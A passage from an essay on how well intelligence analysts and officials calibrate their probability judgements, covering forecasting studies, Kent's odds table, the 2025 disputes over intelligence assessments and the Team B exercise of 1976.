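People usually become more overconfident as questions get harder, but these analysts were most underconfident on the harder questions and on those that mattered more for policy. Mandel and Barnes suspect the analysts were careful because they had to defend their forecasts to managers and sceptical readers. A follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, covered 2,013 forecasts expressed in words such as "likely" and again found good calibration with some underconfidence. It found no evidence that the forecasts did well mainly because the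 topics were easy.

An office can be wrong about the one question that leads to a war and still have an excellent average score for the year. If the Canadian analysts had made ten more forecasts on one subject, all at 100% and all wrong, their Brier score would have worsened only from 0.074 to 0.080.

### Scoring vague American reports

American analysts mostly express probabilities in words, so scoring their reports requires turning those words into numbers. In *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts*, Lehner, Michelson and colleagues (2012) asked experienced readers what probability a document implied for each event it mentioned, and averaged the answers. People who had not seen the document then judged whether the event had happened. Asking the forecasters what they had meant could bias the scores because, as the researchers expected, a forecaster who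 said there was "a fair chance" of something will probably remember meaning a high probability if it happened and a low one if it did not.

The method was tried on 14 documents, but only two were NIEs. The rest came from the commercial publishers Stratfor and Jane's. Across all 14, readers put the probability of 51 events at about 90%, and 41 of these (80%) happened, which is mild overconfidence. The two NIEs differed a good deal in how well they separated events that happened from those that did not. In the one on terrorism, the average implied probability was 79% for events that happened and 54% for those that did not. In the 2007 estimate on Iraq's stability, the figures were 62% and 58%, so a reader could hardly have used it to tell what would happen. But these figures are based on only 63 events, and when two judges both gave a verdict on whether an event had occurred, they disagreed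 about one time in five.

A later study used only American intelligence reports, each the consensus of analysts from several agencies. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, took 99 forecasts from 41 reports published between 2012 and 2014. The results were poor:

| Probability that readers inferred | Events | Share that happened |
|---|---|---|
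| about 10% | 19 | 21% |
| about 30% | 29 | 3% |
| about 50% | 22 | 9% |
| about 70% | 24 | 33% |
| about 90% | 5 | 60% |

If the reports had been well calibrated, about 43 of the 99 events would have happened, but only 18 did. The probabilities were too high on the whole, which is slightly different from overconfidence. Analysts who gave an event a 70% chance when its real chance was nearer 33% were too confident, but those who gave events a 30% chance when almost none of them happened were not confident enough that the events wouldn't happen.

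The scoring method may explain part of the error. To make vague passages testable, the researchers often gave them exact thresholds. In one hypothetical example, they turn a warning of "widespread fighting" between two groups into a question about whether the groups will kill at least 100 people in a week. The narrower event is less likely, and readers might not have allowed for this. But the average error was no smaller on the 28 questions that kept the reports' vague wording.

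The readers also disagreed about what the reports meant. On 22 of the 83 questions that at least two of them answered, their probabilities differed by 50 percentage points or more. Some of the measured error therefore comes from how the readers interpreted the reports, though a minister reading them would have faced the same difficulty.

### Nuclear forecasts

*Learning to Predict Proliferation* (Miller, 2021) examines declassified American estimates from 1957 to 1966 of which countries wanted nuclear weapons. Almost 80% of the testable judgements were correct, but accuracy improved sharply over the decade. The paper's online appendix shows that only 6 of the 14 judgements expressed as certain in 1957 and 1958 came true, compared with 29 of 31 from 1960 to 1966.

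Most of the early errors were false alarms. The agencies repeatedly thought that countries such as Canada, Sweden and Japan meant to acquire the bomb. Miller concludes that the agencies learned from these failures, and considers other explanations in the appendix but finds little support for them. Spy satellites, for instance, came into use just before the estimates improved, but they mostly photographed countries other than those where the agencies' accuracy rose. However, all the judgements from the 1950s come from only two estimates, and judgements in the same document tend to share assumptions. The poor early record may therefore reflect one or two bad ideas repeated across many countries.

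Other studies of nuclear estimates disagree about how alarmist the estimates have been. Yusuf (2009), in *Predicting Proliferation*, found persistent errors since the start of the Cold War, most of them pessimistic. *Separating isotope facts from fallacies* compares American, British and West German estimates of India and Argentina and finds that the agencies did not habitually exaggerate unless they expected an arms race. A scholar writing for Good Authority calculated that American and British nuclear estimates were right well over 90% of the time, while those of continental European agencies were wrong half the time.

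### Officials answering on their own

Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) is the best-known study of experts' forecasts. Over many years, he asked political experts precise questions and collected more than 10,000 predictions about 57 countries. Mandel and Barnes summarise the result as overconfidence. The experts did better than undergraduates, but good statistical models beat even the best of them. The best forecasters' predictions explained about 20% of the variation in outcomes, compared with 76% for the Canadian analysts' predictions.

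Many of Tetlock's experts were not officials. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) surveyed 1,894 military officers and civilian officials attending four defence colleges, who came from more than forty NATO allies and partners. Each person judged how likely each of 30 to 40 statements was to be true, such as the statement that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined.

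When the officials gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true 57% of the time. Statements they put at 10% were true 32% of the time, and when they claimed complete certainty, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. The statements they thought more likely were true more often, but the officials were so overconfident that about two-thirds of them got worse Brier scores than they would have by answering 50% to everything.

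They were also too ready to believe whatever claim they were asked about. Friedman asked some officials how likely it was that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and asked others the reverse. The two average answers should add up to about 100%, but across 280 such pairs they added up to 110%. Something similar may have happened with Iraq's tubes, where analysts spent more effort checking whether Iraq could use them in centrifuges than whether they fitted a rocket.

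A brief warning reduced the officials' overconfidence. Those who first spent about two minutes reading that earlier groups had been too sure of themselves had an average Brier score of 0.274, against 0.291 for those who had not read this (lower is better). They would still have done better by always saying 50%, which gives a score of 0.25.

### Why the results differ

The table below compares the studies. The gap is calculated in the same way as the 13 points for the Canadian forecasts, except for Friedman's survey, where the figures are for statements that the officials judged 10% and 90% likely to be true.

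| Study | What it scored | Gap in percentage points | Main fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandel and Barnes | 1,514 Canadian forecasts | 13 | too cautious |
| Lehner and colleagues | 187 forecasts, mostly commercial | 13 | somewhat too sure at 90% |
| Tetlock | more than 10,000 expert predictions | 16 | too sure |
| Stastny and Lehner | 99 forecasts in American reports | 31 | predicted too many events |
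| Miller's appendix, 1957–58 | 42 nuclear judgements | 43 | predicted too many bombs |
| Miller's appendix, 1960–66 | 152 nuclear judgements | 11 | no strong bias |
| Friedman | 50,408 survey answers | 22 and 33 | much too sure |

Review probably explains some of the difference. A manager and usually several colleagues reviewed each Canadian forecast before anyone outside saw it, whereas officials in Friedman's survey gave first impressions. Friedman acknowledges that his results measure intuition, but argues that they still matter because first impressions influence later analysis and senior officials often decide without much analysis. Review can also fail, since several agencies had agreed on the American reports from 2012 to 2014 and on the Iraq estimate. Groups can reduce their members' biases, but can make those biases worse when the members think alike.

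The choice of questions also matters. An analyst writing a report can leave out whatever seems impossible to judge, while someone taking a survey has to answer what the researcher asks. If the researcher picks facts that surprise people, even sensible respondents will look overconfident. Members of the public who took one of Friedman's surveys were about as overconfident as the officials, which could be partly because of the questions, or because officials have the same biases as everyone else. The officials did even worse on 2,546 forecasts of future events, so their overconfidence was not limited to quiz facts.

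None of these studies provides much evidence about rare judgements with very high stakes. The Canadian analysts were more cautious about important questions, which is reassuring, but those questions were just the more significant part of a division's ordinary output. Few governments decide on war often enough to test whether their prewar estimates are calibrated.

The studies also leave out much of what governments most want to know. Mandel and Barnes began with 3,881 judgements and could score only 39% of them. A quarter of the total explained events instead of predicting them. Another 15% were conditional forecasts of what would follow if something else happened first. A government deciding whether to act depends heavily on conditional forecasts to learn what its action would lead to. The flat claim that Iraq "has" chemical weapons would not have counted either, since it was not a forecast.

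Even a clear forecast can be hard to score. In 1969 Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee predicted that India would not develop a nuclear capability within five years. India tested a nuclear device five years and four months later. *Separating isotope facts from fallacies* notes that the prediction was literally correct, but it would have been little comfort to a minister who had relied on it.

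### The Space Shuttle

Engineers can sometimes check a probability against repeated trials. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the Rogers commission, which investigated the breakup of the Space Shuttle Challenger in January 1986. In an appendix to its report, he compared estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle on any one flight. Working engineers put it near 1 in 100, and NASA's managers put it near 1 in 100,000. If the managers had been right, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for about 270 years and expected to lose only one.

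NASA lost two Shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68. The chance of losing two or more would be about 39% if the risk per flight were 1 in 100, and about one in a million if it were 1 in 100,000.

This case also comes from a disaster inquiry, so it cannot show how often engineering estimates go wrong. But the managers' figure was clearly poorly supported even before the accident. All 24 earlier shuttle flights had returned. That record would be almost certain if the risk were 1 in 100,000, but it would also have a 79% chance if the risk were 1 in 100, so it was only weak evidence for the managers' figure. NASA would have needed about 300,000 flights without a loss to establish that figure from flights alone at the usual 95% standard. The figure therefore had to depend on engineering judgement, and the working engineers thought the risk was a thousand times higher.

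### What this means for contested technical questions

None of these studies scored a large set of technical judgements on which specialists disagreed. The nuclear estimates come closest, but they mostly concern what governments wanted, not what equipment could do. New technologies, including AI, often have no long record of earlier judgements to score.

The evidence justifies more suspicion of a judgement that a few people made quickly, on a question where they had never learned how often they were right. It does not justify marking down every official probability by a fixed amount, which would have made the Canadian forecasts worse. The direction of the likely error also depends on the case. The American reports and the early nuclear estimates predicted too many events and threats, while NASA's managers underestimated the danger in their own programme.

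On most contested technical questions, a minister who is told that a threat has a 90% probability has no record of how accurate the analysts' past estimates were, and so can't tell how far to trust the figure. The true probability is probably at least 90% if the analysts are like the Canadians, but nearer 57% if they are like the officials in Friedman's survey. A 57% probability could justify a cheap precaution but not a war.

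## What happens to doubt on its way to the decision-maker?

In March 1951 American intelligence agencies warned that an attack on Yugoslavia by Soviet satellite states that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later the chairman of the State Department's planning staff asked Sherman Kent, one of the officials behind the estimate, what odds the phrase meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This jolted the chairman, whose staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds.

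Kent then asked his colleagues on the board that had agreed the wording what odds they had meant by it. He recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that their answers ranged from about 20% to 80%. This shook him more than the planning staff's misreading, because the board members had worked over the text together and still misunderstood one another. It was the 29th estimate his office had produced, and he wondered how many of the others had the same problem.

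No attack came in 1951, but the confusion could have mattered. Suppose arming Yugoslavia was justified only if an attack was more than 40% likely. A board member who put the chance at 20% should have opposed sending arms, and one who put it at 80% should have supported it, yet both approved the same sentence. Nobody could record a dissent about the odds, because the members didn't know they disagreed.

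### Kent's odds table

Kent and a colleague, the lawyer Max Foster, tried to fix the meaning of the words. They began with 11 phrases and gave each its own odds, but decided that intelligence was rarely good enough to support such fine distinctions. They then started from the odds and settled on five grades:

| Phrase | Probability |
|---|---|
| almost certain | 93%, give or take about 6 points |
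| probable | 75%, give or take about 12 |
| chances about even | 50%, give or take about 10 |
| probably not | 30%, give or take about 10 |
| almost certainly not | 7%, give or take about 5 |

They used "possible" only for important events that were neither certain nor impossible, when the evidence gave no basis for estimating the odds. They did not allow writers to modify the word, which ruled out "serious possibility". Kent also disliked "appears", "suggests" and "reportedly", because they let writers hint at a judgement without taking responsibility for it.

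Some colleagues laughed at the scheme. Others, whom Kent called the "poets", thought it gave language a false precision. Their best argument was that many readers were poets too and would miss the exact meaning however carefully the analysts chose their words. Kent admitted this was true. He also could not enforce the scheme, because no drafter would tell the head of the CIA that a phrase he had just written on the draft was not allowed.

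The table can mislead even someone who knows it. Kent noticed that calling an important event with a 30% chance "improbable" makes it sound more remote than the writer intends. If a precaution is worth taking at any probability above 20%, an event that will "probably not" happen still justifies it. The scale in Directive 203 has the same drawback.

### What readers take the words to mean

Experiments have mostly supported Kent's worry. Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, a survey published alongside Kent's article, found general agreement on "probable" and a few equivalents, but much disagreement about other terms. *Handbook for Decision Analysis* (Barclay, Brown and colleagues, 1977) described a test that Heuer's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999) later made well known to analysts. In the test, 23 NATO officers, all used to reading intelligence reports, read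 sentences that were identical except for the expression of probability. They broadly agreed on what percentage "better than even" meant, but differed widely on most of the other expressions.

The largest tests come from climate science. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses the research for governments, defines "very likely" as a probability above 90%. The psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues showed sentences from its reports to members of the public in 24 countries. According to Fordham University, where Budescu works, the vast majority took "very likely" to mean about 70%. People generally read the panel's terms as closer to 50% than the scientists intended. *Lost in translation*, a comparison of British and Chinese readers, found that Chinese readers' interpretations were much further from the official meanings than British readers' and varied more.

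These readers saw more doubt than the authors meant to express, but a vague phrase can also hide doubt. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the American Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance of success at about 30%, but told President Kennedy in writing that the plan had "a fair chance". The general who wrote the report thought readers would take the phrase to mean "not too good", but Kennedy thought it meant the odds were favourable (retold in Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018, *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*).

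Readers may understand a report's wording and still not accept its judgement. Stastny and Lehner asked analysts for their own probabilities before and after reading American intelligence reports, and found that the reports did not make them more accurate on average. Some analysts moved their probabilities in the opposite direction from the one a report implied, and doing so tended to make them more accurate. Clearer wording helps decision-makers understand what a report's writers think, but this is useful only if the writers are well informed.

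Budescu's remedy is to print a range of numbers next to each term. In his international study, this doubled the share of readers who interpreted the most extreme terms as the panel intended. Budescu (2016) also proposed letting authors narrow the range when the evidence allows. If "likely" normally covers 60–85%, for example, they could write "likely (65–75%)".

### How much accuracy do words lose?

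Friedman, Baker and colleagues measured how much accuracy forecasts lose when vague categories replace exact percentages. They used 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 volunteers made between 2011 and 2015 in a tournament funded by a US intelligence research agency. The 380 questions included whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a given date. The researchers replaced each percentage with the midpoint of its category, then calculated how much worse the Brier scores became.

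They tested the official seven-step scale and two cruder ones. The three-step scale represented reports that give only low, moderate or high confidence, which many readers treat as a probability. The two-step scale represented phrases such as "we assess", which convey only that the analysts think something is more likely than not.

| Forecasters | Seven steps | Three steps | Two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
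| All | 0.7% worse | 11.8% worse | 31.4% worse |
| Untrained individuals | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Trained groups | 0.8% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| Superforecasters (the top 2%) | 6.1% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

The best forecasters lost the most accuracy because they could often justify probabilities near 0% or 100%. Suppose a forecaster says 98% and is right 98% of the time, which gives her an expected Brier score of 0.020. The three-step scale turns any forecast between 67% and 100% into 83%, which worsens her score to 0.041. The official scale turns her 98% into 97%, which barely changes her score. A few extreme cases inflate the superforecasters' average loss, but their median loss on the three-step scale was still 55%.

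Most forecasters therefore lose very little by using the official scale, provided that everyone interprets each term as the midpoint of its range. Readers do not, so the real loss from using words is probably larger. The volunteers also forecast events an average of about 76 days ahead, and none of the questions concerned a hidden fact, such as whether a country already had a weapon.

### Do numbers make officials reckless?

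Many intelligence officials resist stating probabilities as numbers because they fear that a percentage makes a guess look scientific and encourages rash decisions. In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) tested this concern on 407 national security officials, most of them American military officers.

In one scenario, officials considered a raid to free three aid workers held in Syria. Some read that the hostages were "likely" to be at the site and that soldiers would "very likely" get them out alive if they were. Others were given these chances as 65% and 80%. Among the 199 officials at one military college, average support for the raid on a seven-point scale was 5.33 for those who read the words and 4.52 for those who read the numbers. Support for waiting for more information was higher with numbers, at 4.11 compared with 3.14.

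This is the opposite of what the critics feared, but the evidence is weaker than it first appears. A second group of 208 officials read three scenarios in several versions. Numbers made them significantly more cautious about the version of the hostage raid that the first group had read, but had almost no effect on their support across all three scenarios combined. A larger sample of the American public did become more cautious overall.

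The study did not establish why numbers had this effect. Perhaps people can multiply numbers but not words. With a 65% chance that the hostages are there, and an 80% chance of rescuing them if they are, the chance of success is only 52% (0.65 × 0.8). The words "likely" and "very likely" together suggest a higher chance than that.

The results were less favourable when officials had to produce the probabilities themselves. They answered 35 questions about world affairs, either in percentages or by choosing from seven phrases. Those using percentages had 14% worse Brier scores because they chose more extreme probabilities. Their answers were on average 26 percentage points from 50%, compared with 19 for those using phrases.

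The size of this penalty is uncertain, because people may not have used the phrases as instructed, and other ways of scoring the phrases reduce the difference to between 6% and 11%. The penalty came mostly from the weakest performers, and there was no significant difference among the better half of the officials. The study cites evidence that an hour of training can markedly reduce such overconfidence. The Canadian analysts who gave their managers percentages were, if anything, too cautious, so careful review may be enough to prevent overconfidence.

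On balance, the case for giving decision-makers numbers is good. Numbers can also reveal disagreements, as when President Obama's advisers gave him different probabilities that Osama bin Laden was in the compound he was considering raiding.

### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

A government might hide its doubts for fear that people will stop believing it. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) examined this concern in four online experiments with 4,249 people and a field test on the BBC News website.

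In the first experiment, some people read that an official report put British unemployment at 1,484,000. A second group also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and a third group read, instead of a range, that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". Average trust in the number, on a seven-point scale, was 4.52 with no mention of uncertainty, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the vague sentence. The difference between the first two was not statistically significant. The range did not reduce trust in the people who wrote the report either. The vague sentence reduced it slightly, but this effect did not reappear in the second experiment.

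Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, repeated the test early in the Covid-19 pandemic with 10,519 people in 12 countries. They told people that about 17% of infected people in their seventies needed hospital care, and gave some of them a range of 10% to 34%. Even this wide range only slightly reduced trust in the number and had no effect on trust in its source. Saying only that the figure was uncertain reduced trust in both.

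Earlier research was more mixed. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes a study of environmental risks in which about a third of people thought that discussing a range made the government seem less competent. The newer experiments are much larger and generally more reassuring, but they measure what people say after reading a short text, not how years of admitting doubt in public affect an agency.

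People may also notice that a number is uncertain without taking in how uncertain it is. When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the width of the unemployment range, people's sense of how uncertain the figure was did not change significantly. So besides giving an honest range, it helps to say what the range means for the decision, for instance that action makes sense at the top of the range but not at the bottom.

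### What summaries leave out

Some doubts make it into a document but disappear when someone shortens it. Kent's office once had to produce tables showing how another country might divide a future stockpile of nuclear material among weapons that did not yet exist. The text contained warnings, but the staff feared that readers would separate the tables from them, so they printed a notice in red across the tables telling people not to use the figures without the warnings.

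That precaution was unusual. Kesselman (2008), in *Verbal probability expressions in national intelligence estimates*, studied the key judgements of estimates from the 1950s to the 2000s. Of the 50 expressions she examined, "will" was by far the most common, with more than 700 occurrences. Some of these may have been qualified by "probably", but "will" on its own expresses no doubt. Doubt can also be lost when officials then shorten an estimate for the public, as happened with the published White Paper on Iraq.

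Doubt can be lost in a summary without anyone acting dishonestly. Whoever reduces ninety pages to five has to cut something, and a sentence about the weakness of a source looks easier to cut than the judgement that depends on it. A probability next to the judgement is more likely to survive, because an official copying "likely (65–75%)" would have to remove the number deliberately, while a caveat on page 40 can be lost just because the official didn't read that far.

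### Manski and "incredible certitude"

The economist Charles Manski has argued since 2011 that governments and their advisers routinely express "incredible certitude", his term for exact predictions that depend on assumptions nobody can defend. He reasons that stronger assumptions allow stronger conclusions but make those conclusions less credible. An honest analyst would show how the answer changes as the assumptions weaken, and would often have to give a wide range.

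Manski's best-known example is the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates what proposed American laws will cost. In March 2010 it told Congress that the health care reform then under debate would reduce federal deficits by $138 billion over ten years. The figure depended on how millions of people, employers and insurers would respond to a complicated law, but the office gave no range. Manski, who does not accuse the office of bias, calls such a figure a "conventional certitude", a number that people in Washington agree to treat as true because they need a common basis for negotiation.

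Manski describes incentives that reward certainty at several stages. Researchers get more attention for strong findings than for weak ones, the public prefers advisers who offer simple answers, and politicians ask for a single number. He repeats a story in which an economist gave President Lyndon Johnson a forecast as a range, and Johnson replied that ranges were for cattle.

These incentives are strongest when people judge advisers one case at a time. Suppose two advisers assess a series of threats that each have a 60% chance of being real. One says 60% every time and the other says 95%. In any single case, the second adviser has a 60% chance of looking better. The second adviser's overconfidence becomes obvious only if somebody scores both advisers over many cases.

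The budget office's practice of giving a single figure has some merit, because Congress has to enforce spending limits and a range would let each party choose the end it liked. Manski replies that a legislature can use a central figure for its rules and still learn how far off that figure might be. His argument seems right for budgets and is even more persuasive for intelligence, where no rule requires a single number.

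Manski also gives an example of why a second assessment may not be enough. In the 1990s two research organisations, RAND and the Institute for Defense Analyses, studied how to reduce cocaine use in the United States. RAND favoured treating heavy users, while the institute favoured attacking the supply abroad. Manski chaired a National Research Council committee that examined both studies and concluded that neither was a sound basis for policy. He calls such conflicts between confident studies "dueling certitudes". A minister with two confident reports can pick the one she prefers, unless somebody explains which assumptions make them differ.

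### Three disputes in 2025

In July 2025 the CIA published its review of the January 2017 assessment of Russian interference in the American presidential election. The dispute was mainly about the judgement that Vladimir Putin had "aspired" to help Donald Trump win. The CIA and FBI had high confidence in it, while the National Security Agency had moderate confidence.

The CIA's reviewers thought that moderate confidence would have been right, because the judgement depended on too little corroborated intelligence. They reported that two senior CIA managers responsible for Russia had wanted to leave the judgement out. They criticised the rushed drafting and the close involvement of John Brennan, then the CIA's director, but called the overall assessment defensible. John Ratcliffe, the director who ordered the review, went much further and accused Brennan and others of manipulating intelligence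 to damage Trump. Brennan rejected the accusation. His side can point to a 2020 report by the Republican-led Senate intelligence committee, which found the assessment sound and the difference in confidence levels justified.

Readers could still see the disagreement, because the key judgements gave both confidence levels. But as Friedman, Baker and colleagues point out, those key judgements used none of the probability terms defined in the same document, so readers had to guess how likely the judgement was to be true, as they did with the opening clause of the 2007 Iran estimate. The review supports a charge of modest overconfidence on one point but is much weaker evidence for Ratcliffe's charge about motive.

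The second dispute began on 22 June 2025, when American aircraft bombed three Iranian nuclear sites. Trump announced within hours that Iran's main enrichment facilities had been "completely and totally obliterated". Two days later CNN and other news organisations reported that the Defense Intelligence Agency thought the strikes had delayed Iran's programme by only a few months.

The agency had low confidence in this early assessment and expected to revise it. The White House called it wrong, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, attacked the press for giving so much attention to a preliminary, low-confidence report. Ratcliffe said that newer intelligence showed that Iran would need years to rebuild several key facilities, and the Pentagon later estimated a delay of up to two years. The head of the International Atomic Energy Agency thought Iran could be enriching some uranium again within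 months.

Hegseth was right that a first look at bomb damage deserves little weight. But low confidence in an estimate of a short delay is not evidence of a long one, and the president had made his own claim before anyone could have assessed the damage properly. Some of the estimates were also compatible, because Iran could need years to rebuild a large plant and only months to start a few centrifuges elsewhere. The public argument about whether the sites were "obliterated" left out that distinction. In August Hegseth dismissed the agency's head, Lieutenant General Jeffrey Kruse. Officials cited a loss of confidence in him and gave no detailed reason.

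The third dispute concerned the Venezuelan gang Tren de Aragua. In March 2025 Trump invoked a 1798 wartime law to deport alleged members, claiming the gang was acting at the direction of Venezuela's government. In April the National Intelligence Council concluded that Venezuela's government probably had no policy of cooperating with the gang and was not directing its operations in the United States. The FBI partly disagreed because it believed some Venezuelan officials were helping members migrate. The council's memorandum became public in early May. About a week later Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, dismissed the council's acting head, Michael Collins, and his deputy.

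Gabbard's office said she was ending the politicisation of intelligence, and officials said whistleblowers had accused Collins of political bias. Critics thought she was punishing the two for an inconvenient judgement. The New York Times reported emails in which her acting chief of staff had asked for rewriting so that nobody could use the document against Gabbard or the president. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, said that without evidence to justify the dismissals, analysts would conclude that their jobs depended on agreeing with the president.

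The timing and the emails give the critics a serious case, but neither proves why Gabbard acted. Himes's point holds whatever her motive was. Analysts elsewhere could see that two senior officials had lost their posts soon after contradicting the president, and they had no way to check the accusations of bias. The memorandum had kept its main judgement and recorded the FBI's disagreement. Any doubts lost because of the removals would be missing from later estimates, and readers could not tell.

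### Which remedy fits which loss

In the cases of Yugoslavia and the Bay of Pigs, the writers were willing to share their view, but their wording failed to convey it. Governments can easily fix this by putting a probability beside phrases that express likelihood and giving some training to the people who choose the numbers. A probability would also have made the Russia assessment clearer, although it would not have shown readers how good the sources were.

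Better wording doesn't help if the doubt is in a part of the document that nobody reads. The solution is to put the main weakness of the evidence in the summary, next to the judgement it affects, and to let the drafters and any dissenting agency check every shorter version before it goes out. Leaks and public statements don't go through this check, as the dispute over Iran's nuclear sites showed.

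Neither measure protects an analyst who expects to lose a job for expressing doubt. Numbers could even make things worse, because "40%" is easier to hold against someone than "may". Scoring analysts' accuracy over many judgements would reduce the reward for sounding certain, and rules that make it hard to dismiss analysts without stated reasons would reduce the risk of disagreeing. A second team would help with this only if the official who could punish the first team had no power over the second.

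## What did the Team B exercise of 1976 show?

In the autumn of 1976 the CIA gave outside experts access to its secret files on Soviet nuclear forces and let them write assessments to compete with that year's National Intelligence Estimate (NIE). The outsiders became known as Team B, and the officials drafting the NIE as Team A. The exercise is the best-known American trial of a competing assessment. Team B argued that the official estimates had played down the Soviet threat for years. Evidence that has emerged since the Cold War shows that Team B exaggerated most of the dangers that can now be checked, and that the official estimates exaggerated some of them too.

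### Too many missiles, then too few

The dispute grew out of two decades of wrong forecasts about Soviet intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). The former State Department official Raymond Garthoff, in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, sets the forecasts beside the number of launchers the Soviet Union actually had:

| Year of NIE | Forecast | Actual number |
|---|---|---|
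| 1957 | up to 500 by mid-1961 | 4 |
| 1961 (June) | up to 400 by mid-1964 | 209 |
| 1963 | 400–700 by 1969 | 858 |
| 1964 | 400–700 by mid-1970 | 1,371 |
| 1965 | 500–1,000 by mid-1975 | 1,601 |
| 1966 | 800–1,200 by mid-1976 | 1,601 |

The early overestimates caused the "missile gap" scare, the belief that the Soviet Union was pulling far ahead. They began after the Soviet Union tested its first ICBM in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first satellite, that October. The agencies had little information and thought it prudent to assume the worst. The Air Force gave the highest figures, while the Army and Navy gave much lower ones that were closer to the truth. When the Soviet Union stopped testing ICBMs for a long period in 1958 and 1959, the CIA, Army and Navy thought it had run into technical trouble. The Air Force thought the missile worked and that deployment had begun. Satellite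 photographs resolved the dispute in 1961.

The underestimates of the 1960s came from an assumption about what Soviet leaders wanted. The 1965 NIE assumed they wanted "a satisfactory deterrent", which a few hundred well-protected missiles would provide. Garthoff finds this assumption hard to understand, because the United States also wanted a deterrent and was building more than 1,000 missiles. The Air Force's 1964 estimate of between 600 and 900 Soviet missiles by 1970 was also too low.

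### Wohlstetter's charge

In 1974 Albert Wohlstetter, a leading nuclear strategist, published an article accusing the intelligence agencies of persistently underestimating Soviet missile deployments. Most people remembered only the missile gap and assumed the agencies tended to exaggerate. Richard Pipes, the Harvard historian who led the most controversial of the outside panels, reports in *Team B* (1986) that at about the same time the CIA raised its estimate of Soviet military spending from 6–8% of national output to 11–13%.

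These doubts worried the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of business executives, retired officers, scientists and other public figures who reviewed the agencies' work. In August 1975 its chairman, Admiral George Anderson, proposed a "competitive analysis" to President Gerald Ford. William Colby, then head of the CIA and of the intelligence agencies as a whole, opposed it, and the agencies' chiefs unanimously supported him. He suggested that the board first examine the NIE already in progress. Colby also had the CIA review its record on Soviet air defence, missile accuracy and strategic objectives. The board's executive secretary recalled that the results were so damning that Colby's successor, George H. W. Bush, could not refuse an outside review.

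The board found the 1975 NIE weak and repeated its proposal in April 1976. Bush agreed, and by June he and the board had settled the rules. Ford had a political reason to go along. Giordana Pulcini points out in *Breaking the ONE* that hard-liners in his own party opposed détente, his policy of easing tension with the Soviet Union, and were challenging him for the presidential nomination.

### Three panels and one estimate

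Bush set up three outside panels, on low-altitude air defence, missile accuracy and strategic objectives. They worked from the same classified data as the officials already writing the regularly scheduled NIE. The two sides drafted separately, with only occasional contact, and held three formal meetings once the panels had first drafts (Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability*, 1978).

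Accounts differ on who chose the outsiders. The Senate committee found that Bush's representatives made the arrangements but that members of the advisory board actively helped select people. Pipes insisted that the CIA did the searching. He wrote that it asked him to lead the objectives panel only after failing to get two other candidates, and then gave him a list of possible members. He took two generals from the list and proposed other people himself, of whom the CIA approved seven and turned down two.

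Several of the panel's members were known opponents of détente and of the arms talks with Moscow, including Paul Nitze, a former deputy secretary of defence, and Lieutenant General Daniel Graham, the recently retired head of the Defense Intelligence Agency. Graham had formally asked the administration in 1974 to deal with the NIEs' shortcomings, so he was helping to judge his own complaint.

Pipes asked the CIA whether his panel should judge between competing views or argue for an alternative. Officials told him to make as strong a case as he could if he disagreed with the NIE. The introduction to Team B's report, *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), describes the panel's task as finding out whether "a good case could be made" that Soviet aims were more ambitious than the NIEs supposed. No panel was asked to look for evidence that they were less ambitious.

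The objectives panel first met on 25 August and had to finish by early November for its work to be useful to the NIE's drafters. At that meeting, its members decided to survey Soviet strategic policy broadly and criticise the methods behind earlier NIEs rather than write an alternative estimate.

According to the Senate committee, the two technical panels and the officials they met listened to each other, and the panels clearly made a constructive contribution. The discussions of Soviet objectives were much less productive. The agencies had sent fairly junior specialists to debate famous and articulate opponents, and neither side gave much ground on the broader issues.

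Bush and the advisory board's new chairman, Leo Cherne, had ordered secrecy, but details reached the press several times. The Senate committee could not determine who leaked them. The best-known article appeared in *The New York Times* on 26 December 1976, almost eight weeks after Ford lost the presidential election to Jimmy Carter.

### What changed in the official estimate

The Senate committee concluded that press reports were wrong to say Team B had turned the NIE "around 180 degrees." The 1976 NIE was, however, somewhat more pessimistic than its predecessors. Its drafters wrote that Soviet leaders hoped their nuclear forces would give them more freedom of action abroad and were seeking the ability to come out of a nuclear war better placed than the United States. The military agencies dissented because they wanted to go further, and the State Department's intelligence bureau did so because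 it doubted that Soviet leaders considered such an outcome a practical goal.

Team B may have encouraged this change, but it had started earlier. The three military services dissented in 1974, arguing that Soviet leaders expected the strategic balance to shift decisively in their favour, and the 1975 NIE gave more space to Soviet intentions and to disagreements between agencies. Even Team B acknowledged that the NIEs had become more realistic over the previous two years. The change did not last, and by March 1980 the CIA's text again described rough parity and mutual deterrence. Garthoff concludes that the exercise had little direct effect on the estimates, beyond making some of the CIA's statements about Soviet aims more cautious and equivocal.

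### Missile accuracy

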